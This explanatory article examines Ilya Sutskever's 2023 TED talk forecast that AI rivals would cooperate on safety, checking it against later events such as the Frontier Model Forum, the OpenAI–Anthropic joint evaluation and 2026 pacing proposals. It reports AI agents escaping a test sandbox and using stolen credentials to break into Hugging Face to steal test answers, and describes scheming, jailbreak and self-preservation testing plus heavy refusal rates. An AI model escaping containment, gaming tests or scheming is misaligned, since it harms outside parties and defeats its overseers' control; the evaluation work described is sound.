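# Ilya Sutskever's 2023 TED talk "The exciting, perilous journey toward AGI"

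## What Sutskever said in the talk and why he expected cooperation

Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist who was then chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave the short TED talk "The exciting, perilous journey toward AGI" on 17 October 2023. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be powerful enough to be dangerous, and that as people come to see this, even commercial rivals will start to cooperate on safety out of self-interest. On 17 November, OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. TED released the video three days later. Its description, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, places the talk "just weeks before the management shakeup", so Sutskever could not have been commenting on that dispute.

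Sutskever had become known for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the modern boom in neural networks, and later contributed to OpenAI's GPT models. The move against Altman failed within days. Sutskever apologised for his part in it and left OpenAI in May 2024, according to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*. Hetzner (2024) reported that he founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, solely to build a safe AI more capable than any human. By mid-November 2026 SSI had released no model, product or paper.

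### The talk, from "digital brains" to the "force"

Quotations from the talk follow The Singju Post's third-party transcript, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, so individual words may differ from what Sutskever said on stage.

Sutskever began by supposing that computers will one day be at least as smart as people, and that the effects will be vast. He asked whether that would be okay, and said he wanted to point out a "force" that gave him hope. Before explaining it, he described AI as "digital brains inside large computers" and recounted how he came to the subject. At five or six he was struck, almost disturbed, by his own conscious experience. As a teenager he was curious about how intelligence works and got the sense that science did not know. He also thought that AI would matter enormously if anyone could get it to work.

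Sutskever said that the digital brains of 2023 were far less smart than biological ones and had "strange gaps", but that this was temporary. He defined AGI as the stage at which people can teach an AI to do anything that he or someone else can do. In older film interviews he had described AGI as a system that does any human job or task, but better, which seems to put less emphasis on the ability to learn. He gave no test for whether a system has reached AGI.

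His one extended example was healthcare. Patients wait months for a few minutes with a doctor, who can know only part of medicine, and then receive a large bill. An AGI built to be a doctor would know the whole medical literature, have billions of hours of clinical experience, and always be available and extremely cheap. He said people would look back on today's healthcare roughly as we look back on 16th-century dentistry.

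He then turned to the dangers, saying that for every positive application of AGI there will be a negative one. AGI could also work on the next generation of AGI, so the technology would improve itself. The closest precedent he could find was the Industrial Revolution, and he said the change could come faster this time. He also warned that a very powerful AGI might "want to go rogue", since it is an agent, meaning it acts towards goals. He said OpenAI was helping governments prepare and researching how to build AI that would never want to go rogue.

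But a huge number of labs were trying to build AGI too. Even if OpenAI took all the right steps, the others might not. Sutskever's answer to this concern is the "force", which is a claim about how people will behave and does not solve the technical problem of controlling AGI.

### The argument as a chain

Sutskever's evidence was the previous year. Before ChatGPT, the idea that computers would overtake human intelligence had belonged to a few enthusiasts. Then a great many people spoke to a computer and found that it understood them, and the idea spread. He expected the same thing to happen again with each new generation of AI, and more strongly:

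1. AI becomes more capable.
2. People experience this for themselves, including the people who run AI companies and work in them.
3. They come to believe that AGI will be enormously powerful, and that some fear of it is appropriate.
4. Once they believe this, collaborating on safety is in their own interest.
5. They act accordingly, and collective behaviour changes.

Sutskever claimed that people will act "in an unprecedentedly collaborative way out of their own self-interest". His prediction doesn't depend on anyone becoming a better person, so it requires less of the companies than an appeal to conscience would.

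Sutskever made this forecast more firmly for companies than for governments. He said competing companies "will share technical information to make their AI safe" and governments "may even" do so. He added that companies were already cooperating, citing the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body then a few months old, and OpenAI's promise to help a rival that gets close to AGI first.

Sutskever gave no date or level of capability by which any of this should have happened. That makes the prediction hard to refute, since a believer can always wait for the next generation of models. But outsiders can still check whether competitors share safety techniques, and whether they share more as the technology improves. Sutskever never predicted that companies would agree to slow down. The closest he came was the promise to help a rival, under which one company would stop competing.

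The chatbot boom supports the first two steps well and the third to some degree, but Sutskever simply asserted the fourth. A company convinced of AGI's power could just as well conclude that it should build AGI first.

### Testing the self-interest step

A worked example shows when step 4 holds and when it fails. Its numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from Sutskever or from an estimate of real risks.

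Two companies are building the same technology, and each chooses to be careful or to race. If both make the same choice, each gets a payoff of 5. If only one races, the racer gets 10 and the careful company gets 0. A catastrophe would reduce each company's payoff by D, no matter who caused it. The probability of a catastrophe is zero if both are careful, 10% if one races and 15% if both race.

Now take one company and work out its best choice.

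- If its rival is careful, being careful brings 5 and racing brings 10 − 0.1D on average. Racing pays as long as D is below 50.
- If its rival races, being careful brings −0.1D (no market, and still a share of the danger) and racing brings 5 − 0.15D. Racing pays as long as D is below 100.

Three values of D give these average results:

| D | Both careful (each) | Lone racer | Its careful rival | Both race (each) |
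|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 6 | −4 | −1 |
| 80 | 5 | 2 | −8 | −7 |
| 120 | 5 | −2 | −12 | −13 |

When D is below 50, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. So both race, and both do worse than if both had been careful. At D = 40, for example, each ends up with −1 instead of 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), applied the term to the real companies, because any lab that slows down alone risks commercial defeat.

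Above 100, each company does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so the companies don't need an agreement. Between 50 and 100, each does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to change course if both are careful or both are racing.

Sutskever in effect described a rise in D, or at least in the D that companies believe in. On these numbers, he is right that seeing the danger can lead companies to change their behaviour without changing their motives. In the middle range, though, a company will be careful only if it expects its rival to be careful too, which requires trust or some means of verification. It should choose care if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above 100/D − 1, which is two thirds at D = 60 and only a quarter at D = 80. This helps Sutskever's argument, because companies need less trust in each other as they become more afraid.

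Cooperation also requires the companies to share the fear. A company that puts D at 40 will race regardless, and a rival that knows this will race too, even if it puts D at 80. Sutskever mentioned a "huge number of labs", and among that many, one unworried competitor may be enough to keep several worried ones racing.

The potential profit grows with the danger. The AGI that frightens people in step 3 would also make doctors cheap and always available, and whoever sells it first stands to gain a great deal. If all the market payoffs in the example double, both thresholds double, to 100 and 200, and a company whose fear has also doubled is in the same position as before. For the argument to work, fear has to grow faster than ambition, and Sutskever gave no reason to think it will.

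On the other hand, the example demands more cooperation than Sutskever's firmest prediction does. A company gives up much less by sharing safety techniques than by dropping out of a race. If sharing halved both probabilities of catastrophe, two racing companies at D = 40 would get 2 each instead of −1, so both would gladly share and keep racing. The thresholds would double again, because racing had become less dangerous. So when rivals exchange safety research, that supports his prediction about companies, but it is weak evidence that they would also hold back from racing.

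Unlike these two, real companies compete again with every generation of models, which gives them chances to reward a careful rival and punish a reckless one. But D covers only what a company itself would lose. Most of the harm from a catastrophe could fall on people who own no part of either company, and a company acting only in its own interest has no reason to count that harm.

### The race he had described earlier

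Sutskever was well aware that competition could work against cooperation. In a short film the Guardian published on 2 November 2023, between the recording of the talk and its release, he warned of an arms race in which teams competing to build AGI first would have less time to make sure that it cares deeply for humans. He also thought it important that several countries build AGI together.

The interviews were older than their release date suggests. The film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei shot them between 2016 and 2019 for her documentary *iHuman*, according to the Guardian's description. So Sutskever voiced the worry years before ChatGPT and the hope about a year after it. If the talk was his later answer to the worry, it was incomplete, because growing belief in AGI drives the race as well as the cooperation, and he never argued that the cooperation would win. In the example, a race that leaves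 less time for safety raises the 15%. If it rose to 20% and both companies knew it, the upper threshold would fall from 100 to 50, and companies in the middle range would choose care whatever their rival did. Companies that put D below 50 would still race, at a higher risk than before.

### What he said two years later

Sutskever returned to the prediction in November 2025, in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that as AI becomes more powerful, people will change their behaviour and fierce competitors will start to collaborate on safety. He saw the beginnings of this in "a first small step" by OpenAI and Anthropic, which had recently tested each other's models. He added that he had predicted this in one of his talks "about three years ago", but didn't say which one. The prediction matches the content of the TED talk,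 although that talk was only two years old at the time.

He also made a new prediction, that AI will at some point start to feel powerful to the people who work on it, and that all the AI companies will then change how they approach safety and become "much more paranoid". It does not feel powerful to them yet, he said, because they keep seeing it make mistakes. This adds something like a threshold to the chain, though nobody can measure it. It also means that the limited cooperation in 2025 does not count against his view, which makes the view harder to test.

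At least one episode of the kind he meant has since occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios, Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Altman felt the power of the technology, and his company acted with more caution. But this was one company responding to its own accident, so it is better evidence for the paranoia Sutskever expected than for the collaboration.

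Sutskever later changed his mind about the second step of the chain. In 2023 he expected that progress by itself would lead people to experience powerful AI. By 2025 he thought it "very hard to feel the AGI", even for most people in the field, much as young people can talk about being old and frail without really imagining it. He said that an essay about AI has little effect compared with seeing an AI do something. He therefore put more weight than before on releasing AI gradually and in advance, so that people can see what is coming: "You've got to be showing the thing." He expected that governments and the public would then want "to do something". That is firmer than the "may even" of 2023, but a government could want to act without reaching an agreement with any other government. He also said it would help to somehow cap the power of the strongest systems, or to have "some kind of agreement",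 but admitted that he was not sure how to do it.

His own company's strategy fits poorly with this advice. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) describes itself as a "straight-shot" lab, meaning it intends to go directly to superintelligence without selling lesser products first. It plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and to stay insulated from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever told Patel that the argument for this approach is that companies in the market have to take part in a "rat race" that forces them into difficult trade-offs. He also acknowledged the argument against it, that the world learns about powerful AI only by seeing it, and said his change of mind might affect SSI's plans.

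So far it has not visibly done so. Gross left in June 2025 and Sutskever became chief executive. In Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever dismissed rumours of a takeover and wrote that the company had the computing power and the team it needed. A year later, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a tenfold increase in SSI's computing power. NVIDIA did not give the sum, which Bloomberg put at $5 billion, according to Verdict. In August an investor said that SSI was about to launch its first model, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), but no launch followed. As of 14 November 2026 there had been no public demonstration of any kind, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026).

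Sutskever still publicly supports coordination, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists him among the signatories of a July 2026 statement on pacing. But a rival would have very little evidence of whether SSI is being careful or racing. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, says it got "rare access" to the company's research before investing.

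## The examples he gave: an industry forum, a promise to assist a rival and a joint test

In October 2023 Sutskever could point to only two signs that rival companies were beginning to cooperate. The Frontier Model Forum was three months old, and OpenAI's promise to assist a rival had been on its website for five years but had never been used. The joint evaluation, which he cited in November 2025, took place almost two years after the talk.

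### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum as a non-profit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum works on safety best practices, research, and information sharing between companies, governments and others. The information sharing is the direct test of Sutskever's forecast that competitors would exchange technical knowledge to make AI safe.

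The member companies did not sign an agreement to do this until March 2025, seventeen months after the talk. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities**, meaning flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from).
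- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who might be behind them and how they go about it.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons, mounting cyberattacks, or operating autonomously.

Participation is voluntary, and a company can take part in all of this without telling anyone what it is about to train or when it plans to release it.

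In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* gave the fullest public account of what members had shared under their agreement. They had exchanged information of all these kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions whose answers could help either a legitimate researcher or someone planning an attack. If that account is right, competitors are cooperating on safety, as Sutskever said they would.

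But this account comes from the members themselves and includes no figures or names. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described the channel as private in his testimony for a June 2026 hearing (Meserole (2026)). There is good reason to keep it private, because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. It also means outsiders can't tell how often companies share, whether some members only listen, or whether anyone has changed a model because of what they heard.

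OpenAI's security breach in the summer of 2026 shows why this matters. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, pieced together the timeline. As early as May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working in separate test environments were sending each other messages, but did not grasp the significance. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It has since emerged that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems. Only the agreement's members know whether OpenAI gave them an early warning. The agreement clearly covers autonomous behaviour, and such a warning might have led the other companies to check their own test environments sooner.

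The Forum thinks the arrangements need work. In May 2026, its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* called for "clearer frameworks and protections" to encourage companies to share information. One worry is antitrust law. Membership is another gap, and in February the Forum was still only planning a pilot with frontier companies that are not members.

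In the best-documented exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum in April 2026 to help each other detect "adversarial distillation", according to *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, and it is "adversarial" when it breaks the terms of service. The report relied mainly on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed its part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

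This cooperation serves both safety and business, though the business motive is easier to see. Cheap imitations take customers away, and US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit a year. The companies also call it a national security risk, with some justification, because a copy may acquire dangerous abilities without the original developer's safeguards. Still, the three companies would have had reason to work together against copying even if they thought AGI was harmless, so their cooperation is weak evidence for Sutskever's argument that fear of the technology itself brings rivals together.

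It is also cooperation by some competitors against others. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published an analysis that treats distillation as a widely accepted industry technique and the American accusations as part of a wider political campaign. American labs do accept some forms of distillation, such as making smaller versions of their own models. Whoever is right, a channel that American companies use to keep Chinese companies out will not make it easier to bring those companies into a safety agreement later.

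### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in 2018. The company was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It left the details to "case-by-case agreements", but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a more commercial definition than the one Sutskever used on stage.

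His summary of the promise differed from OpenAI's Charter in two ways. According to The Singju Post, he told the audience that if AGI were very close and some other company were "far ahead of us", OpenAI would help that company and in a sense join it. He left out the Charter's condition that the rival be value-aligned and safety-conscious. He also added the condition that the rival be far ahead, whereas the Charter requires only that it be close to reaching AGI first.

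Omitting the condition changes the purpose of the promise. As written, the promise gives other companies a small incentive to be careful, because OpenAI would help only a careful company. It also lets OpenAI keep racing a rival it considers reckless. In Sutskever's version, OpenAI would help whoever was winning, which would end the race but might put the most dangerous developer in charge.

OpenAI came closest to joining a rival a month after the talk. In the days after the board dismissed Altman, its members considered a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. According to press reports at the time, the board approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who turned it down. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he did not know which side had contacted the other first. He said that the idea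 made him very unhappy and that the other directors were more supportive. He also said the proposal went no further because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Sutskever could believe in cooperation in general and still dislike the first concrete offer, though this looks awkward so soon after he had cited OpenAI's willingness to join a competitor as a sign of the times. The clause did not apply, because nobody was claiming that Anthropic was about to build AGI, and the merger was a way out of a leadership crisis. The newsletter issue *AI #141* reads Sutskever's testimony as confirming that the crisis was about Altman's honesty and management style, not AI safety.

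The Charter gained some legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the conditions on which the attorney general agreed not to object. One is that the new corporation will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles" it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain naturally reads this as requiring the corporation to adopt those principles, but the only explicit duty is to publish. OpenAI must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, including changing the corporation's legal mission or moving its headquarters, but the list doesn't include changing the Charter's text.

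In April 2026 OpenAI published a new document, "Our Principles". Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that it doesn't mention stepping aside for a rival. OpenAI instead wrote that it expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before proceeding further". This could be more useful than the earlier promise, because several developers would hold back together, but it is vaguer and specifies no trigger. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a broader shift in the document, away from long-term safety and towards the economic and political effects of AI today.

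On 16 August 2026 OpenAI's Charter page still carried the promise in full, although a newer OpenAI document omitted it. News reports in April that OpenAI had dropped the promise were therefore slightly overstated. In September Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to confirm, in its first annual report on its mission, that it remains committed to the clause, and to describe how it has prepared to use it.

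One can argue that OpenAI should already be assisting a rival. The obvious candidate is Anthropic, which built its reputation on safety. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, less than two years away. Anyone who thought that forecast was more likely than not to be right, and that Anthropic would get there first, could argue that the typical trigger for assistance had been met.

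OpenAI could answer in several ways. It need not accept Anthropic's forecast, and Sutskever himself gave a later one in November 2025, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI that can learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. The Charter also does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". Finally, OpenAI could say that it is ahead. If it gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 65% chance, Anthropic would meet the "better-than-even" threshold, but OpenAI could still expect to be first.

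These replies show that OpenAI has not clearly broken its promise, but also how little the promise binds it. OpenAI itself decides whether each condition has been met, at the point when saying yes would hurt it most. The clause works best when one careful company is clearly ahead, but the pressure to cut corners is probably worst when several companies are about even. Each can then plausibly deny that any other is about to win.

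### The joint evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Each company relaxed some "model-external" safeguards for the other, which surround a model and are not part of its training, because they would have blocked some of the tests.

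OpenAI tested whether models obey the right instructions, withstand jailbreaks, make up facts, and scheme, which here means taking a forbidden action or lying about it. It ran the same tests on its own models for comparison.

| Test | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Users try to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
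| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3, o4-mini and both Claude models mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
| Made-up facts | Factual questions without access to the web | The Claude models refused to answer as often as 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused far less and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 staged tasks, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse |

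In one of the scheming tasks, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, and then finds that breaking the promise would produce a much better result. The two companies' models showed almost no overall difference on these tasks.

The Claude models' refusals meant fewer errors but also fewer correct answers, a trade-off that a single score would hide. On questions about music, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 81% of the time and got only a quarter of the rest right. Opus 4 declined 62% of the time and got half of the rest right. Across all topics in that test, the Claude models and o3 had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

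Anthropic used simulated scenarios to look for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), cooperation with misuse, sabotage and self-preservation. It found no seriously misaligned model, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped more readily with harmful requests, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

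Since the models were public, each company could have run many of its tests on the other's models without asking. But it needed the rival's cooperation to get results from the rival's private tests, run by the people who had designed them and with some safeguards removed. OpenAI's o4-mini looked strong on the company's own jailbreak test but weak in Anthropic's misuse scenarios, so either test alone would have been misleading. Anthropic learned that its models were most vulnerable to a simple trick, in which the user rephrases a harmful request as a question about the past.

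OpenAI also found a fault in its own methods. The Claude models at first seemed somewhat easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's researchers read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader, which tended to mark tactful refusals as failures. The Claude models gave more of these refusals. A company that tests only its own models can easily miss an error like this, because it developed its grader and its models together.

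OpenAI said that most of Anthropic's findings matched priorities it already had, though it valued the less conventional scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing. It also warned against ranking the models, because its researchers had designed most of the scheming tasks to catch OpenAI's own smaller models and each company knew its own systems better than the other's. A more important limitation is that no release depended on the results. Neither company gave the other an unreleased model or a say over a launch, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

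Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude on 29 July 2025, after the joint tests but a month before the results came out. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* explains that Anthropic accused OpenAI's technical staff of using its coding tools before GPT-5's launch, although Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* reports that OpenAI said testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry and called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests.

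Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude but still let it use the model for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This is fairly close to what Sutskever predicted, because the two companies remained fierce competitors but both still treated safety testing as an exception. The limits of that exception may be hard to enforce, since a company that tests a rival's model for safety also learns what the model is good at.

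The companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists no second exchange with OpenAI up to July 2026. Anthropic has continued to test competitors' models on its own, including in an October 2025 study that put more than 300,000 queries to models from four developers, and in a set of July 2026 case studies on models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud. It has also released Petri, an open-source tool that others can use to automate this kind of testing. All this spreads the benefits of cross-testing more widely than a private arrangement between two companies would. But it does not require a rival's consent, so it gives little evidence of whether rivals are willing to cooperate.

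In Sutskever's examples, the companies have cooperated most where they had the least to lose. They apparently still share jailbreaks through the Forum, which requires little sacrifice. OpenAI and Anthropic have once let each other publish their models' failures, which is somewhat harder. OpenAI has only promised to give up the race to help a competitor, which would mean sacrificing most of what it has built, and it left that promise out of its latest principles.

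## Proposals in 2026 for rival companies to slow down together

In 2026 the leaders of several frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models, began to call for pacing, which Sutskever had not predicted. Pacing means that all the leading companies would deliberately slow or limit the growth of AI capabilities at the same time. By 4 December the leaders had announced no signed agreement to do this.

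| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if its rivals verifiably did | Statement |
| July | OpenAI pauses model training after a security breach | Act by one company |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 employees ask Washington for tools to pace AI | Statement |
| September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Act by one company |
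| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower progress | Statement |
| 15 September | OpenAI discloses weeks of safety work with Anthropic and Google | Joint act, contents unpublished |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a safety accord at the White House | Agreement, with no limit on pace |
| 22 November | OpenAI publishes a private measure of its progress | Act by one company |
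| 30 November | OpenAI proposes shared limits | Statement |
| 4 December | Anthropic publishes its own figures in reply | Act by one company |

### Anthropic's offer and the Hugging Face incident

Anthropic made its offer in an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without human help. By then its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay as saying that Anthropic expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. Someone would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who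 settles disputes.

Nobody had built such a system, so Anthropic gave up nothing at the time by making the offer. But rivals learned from it what to expect from Anthropic if they held back. In the two-company example, Anthropic placed itself in the middle range, where a company is careful only if it expects its rival to be careful too.

OpenAI's security breach became public seven weeks later. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system. The models found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet. To steal the answers to the test, they then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days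 before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

OpenAI deactivated the research system and then paused training. Altman described the pause only in general terms, and any company might stop work to repair a flaw like this.

### The July statement and Sutskever's comment

On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but want the option of one.

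Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatories a day after the launch, and the total later reached 1,386. Of the first 20 people listed, seven are from Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five are from Google, including the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Meta and OpenAI (counting its foundation) have three each, including each company's chief scientist. The other two are Sutskever of SSI and John Schulman of Thinking Machines.

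OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their staff were not defying them by signing it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The statement's predecessor, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, had called on all labs to pause training for six months. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed that letter, but no lab paused. The 2026 signatories asked for much less, but many of them run the companies involved.

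Sutskever commented that future AI will be "extraordinarily powerful compared to anything that exists today" and will require "unprecedented measures, such as the ones described here". He added that this can work only internationally, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. In the talk he had been more confident in companies than in governments, but now he endorsed a request to a government and made international action a condition of success. He may have lost some confidence in what companies can do alone, but slowing down also demands far more of them than sharing safety techniques, as he had forecast they would in 2023. Schulman stayed closer to the talk, writing that he would like the labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

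### September: a hint, an essay and an accord

On 11 September, Fortune's editor-in-chief asked Altman why he did not meet with Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to come up with a plan. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes him as replying, "I think that will happen." He declined to say more about private discussions. That week, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

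The next day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, summarises his three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators a place inside the company.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
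3. Democratic governments try to bring authoritarian ones into the effort.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This access may be the most useful part of the plan for a joint slowdown, because evaluators working inside several companies could confirm that each had stopped a training run. Anthropic had asked for this kind of verification in June.

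On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, revealed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). The work had therefore begun before Amodei's essay appeared. Lehane said the companies were trying to "prioritize safety", which gives little idea of what they discussed.

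Two weeks later, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

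The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The regular meetings fit Sutskever's forecast well, but each company can carry out all four layers without slowing down or learning anything about a rival's plans.

### A yardstick for shared limits

A limit on capabilities requires a way to measure them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed on 22 November to measure them by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

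To compute it, testers give the model a passage and record the probability that the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(log₂ p₁ + … + log₂ p_N) / N  
perplexity = 2^loss

Suppose the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 bits per token and the perplexity is 4, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Better predictors have lower loss and perplexity.

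Pachocki argued for this measure on the grounds that most of what modern AI can do comes from a single process, training a predictor on a huge body of text, and that other techniques mainly harness the intelligence this produces. He also published OpenAI's scores. He acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

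On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built a broader proposal on this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted all frontier companies to accept limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a level for the first limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

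Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), offering to collaborate and publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it alone. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its answers and actions. Loss covers only the first stage of training, so a company could stop at the limit there and still make its model more capable afterwards.

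OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering, so a perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's level would hardly have affected it.

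Mowshowitz also warns that scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each needing 2,000 bits in total. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 500, the first has a loss of 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4, while the second has a loss of 4 bits per token and a perplexity of 16. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on a test passage that none of their models had seen in training.

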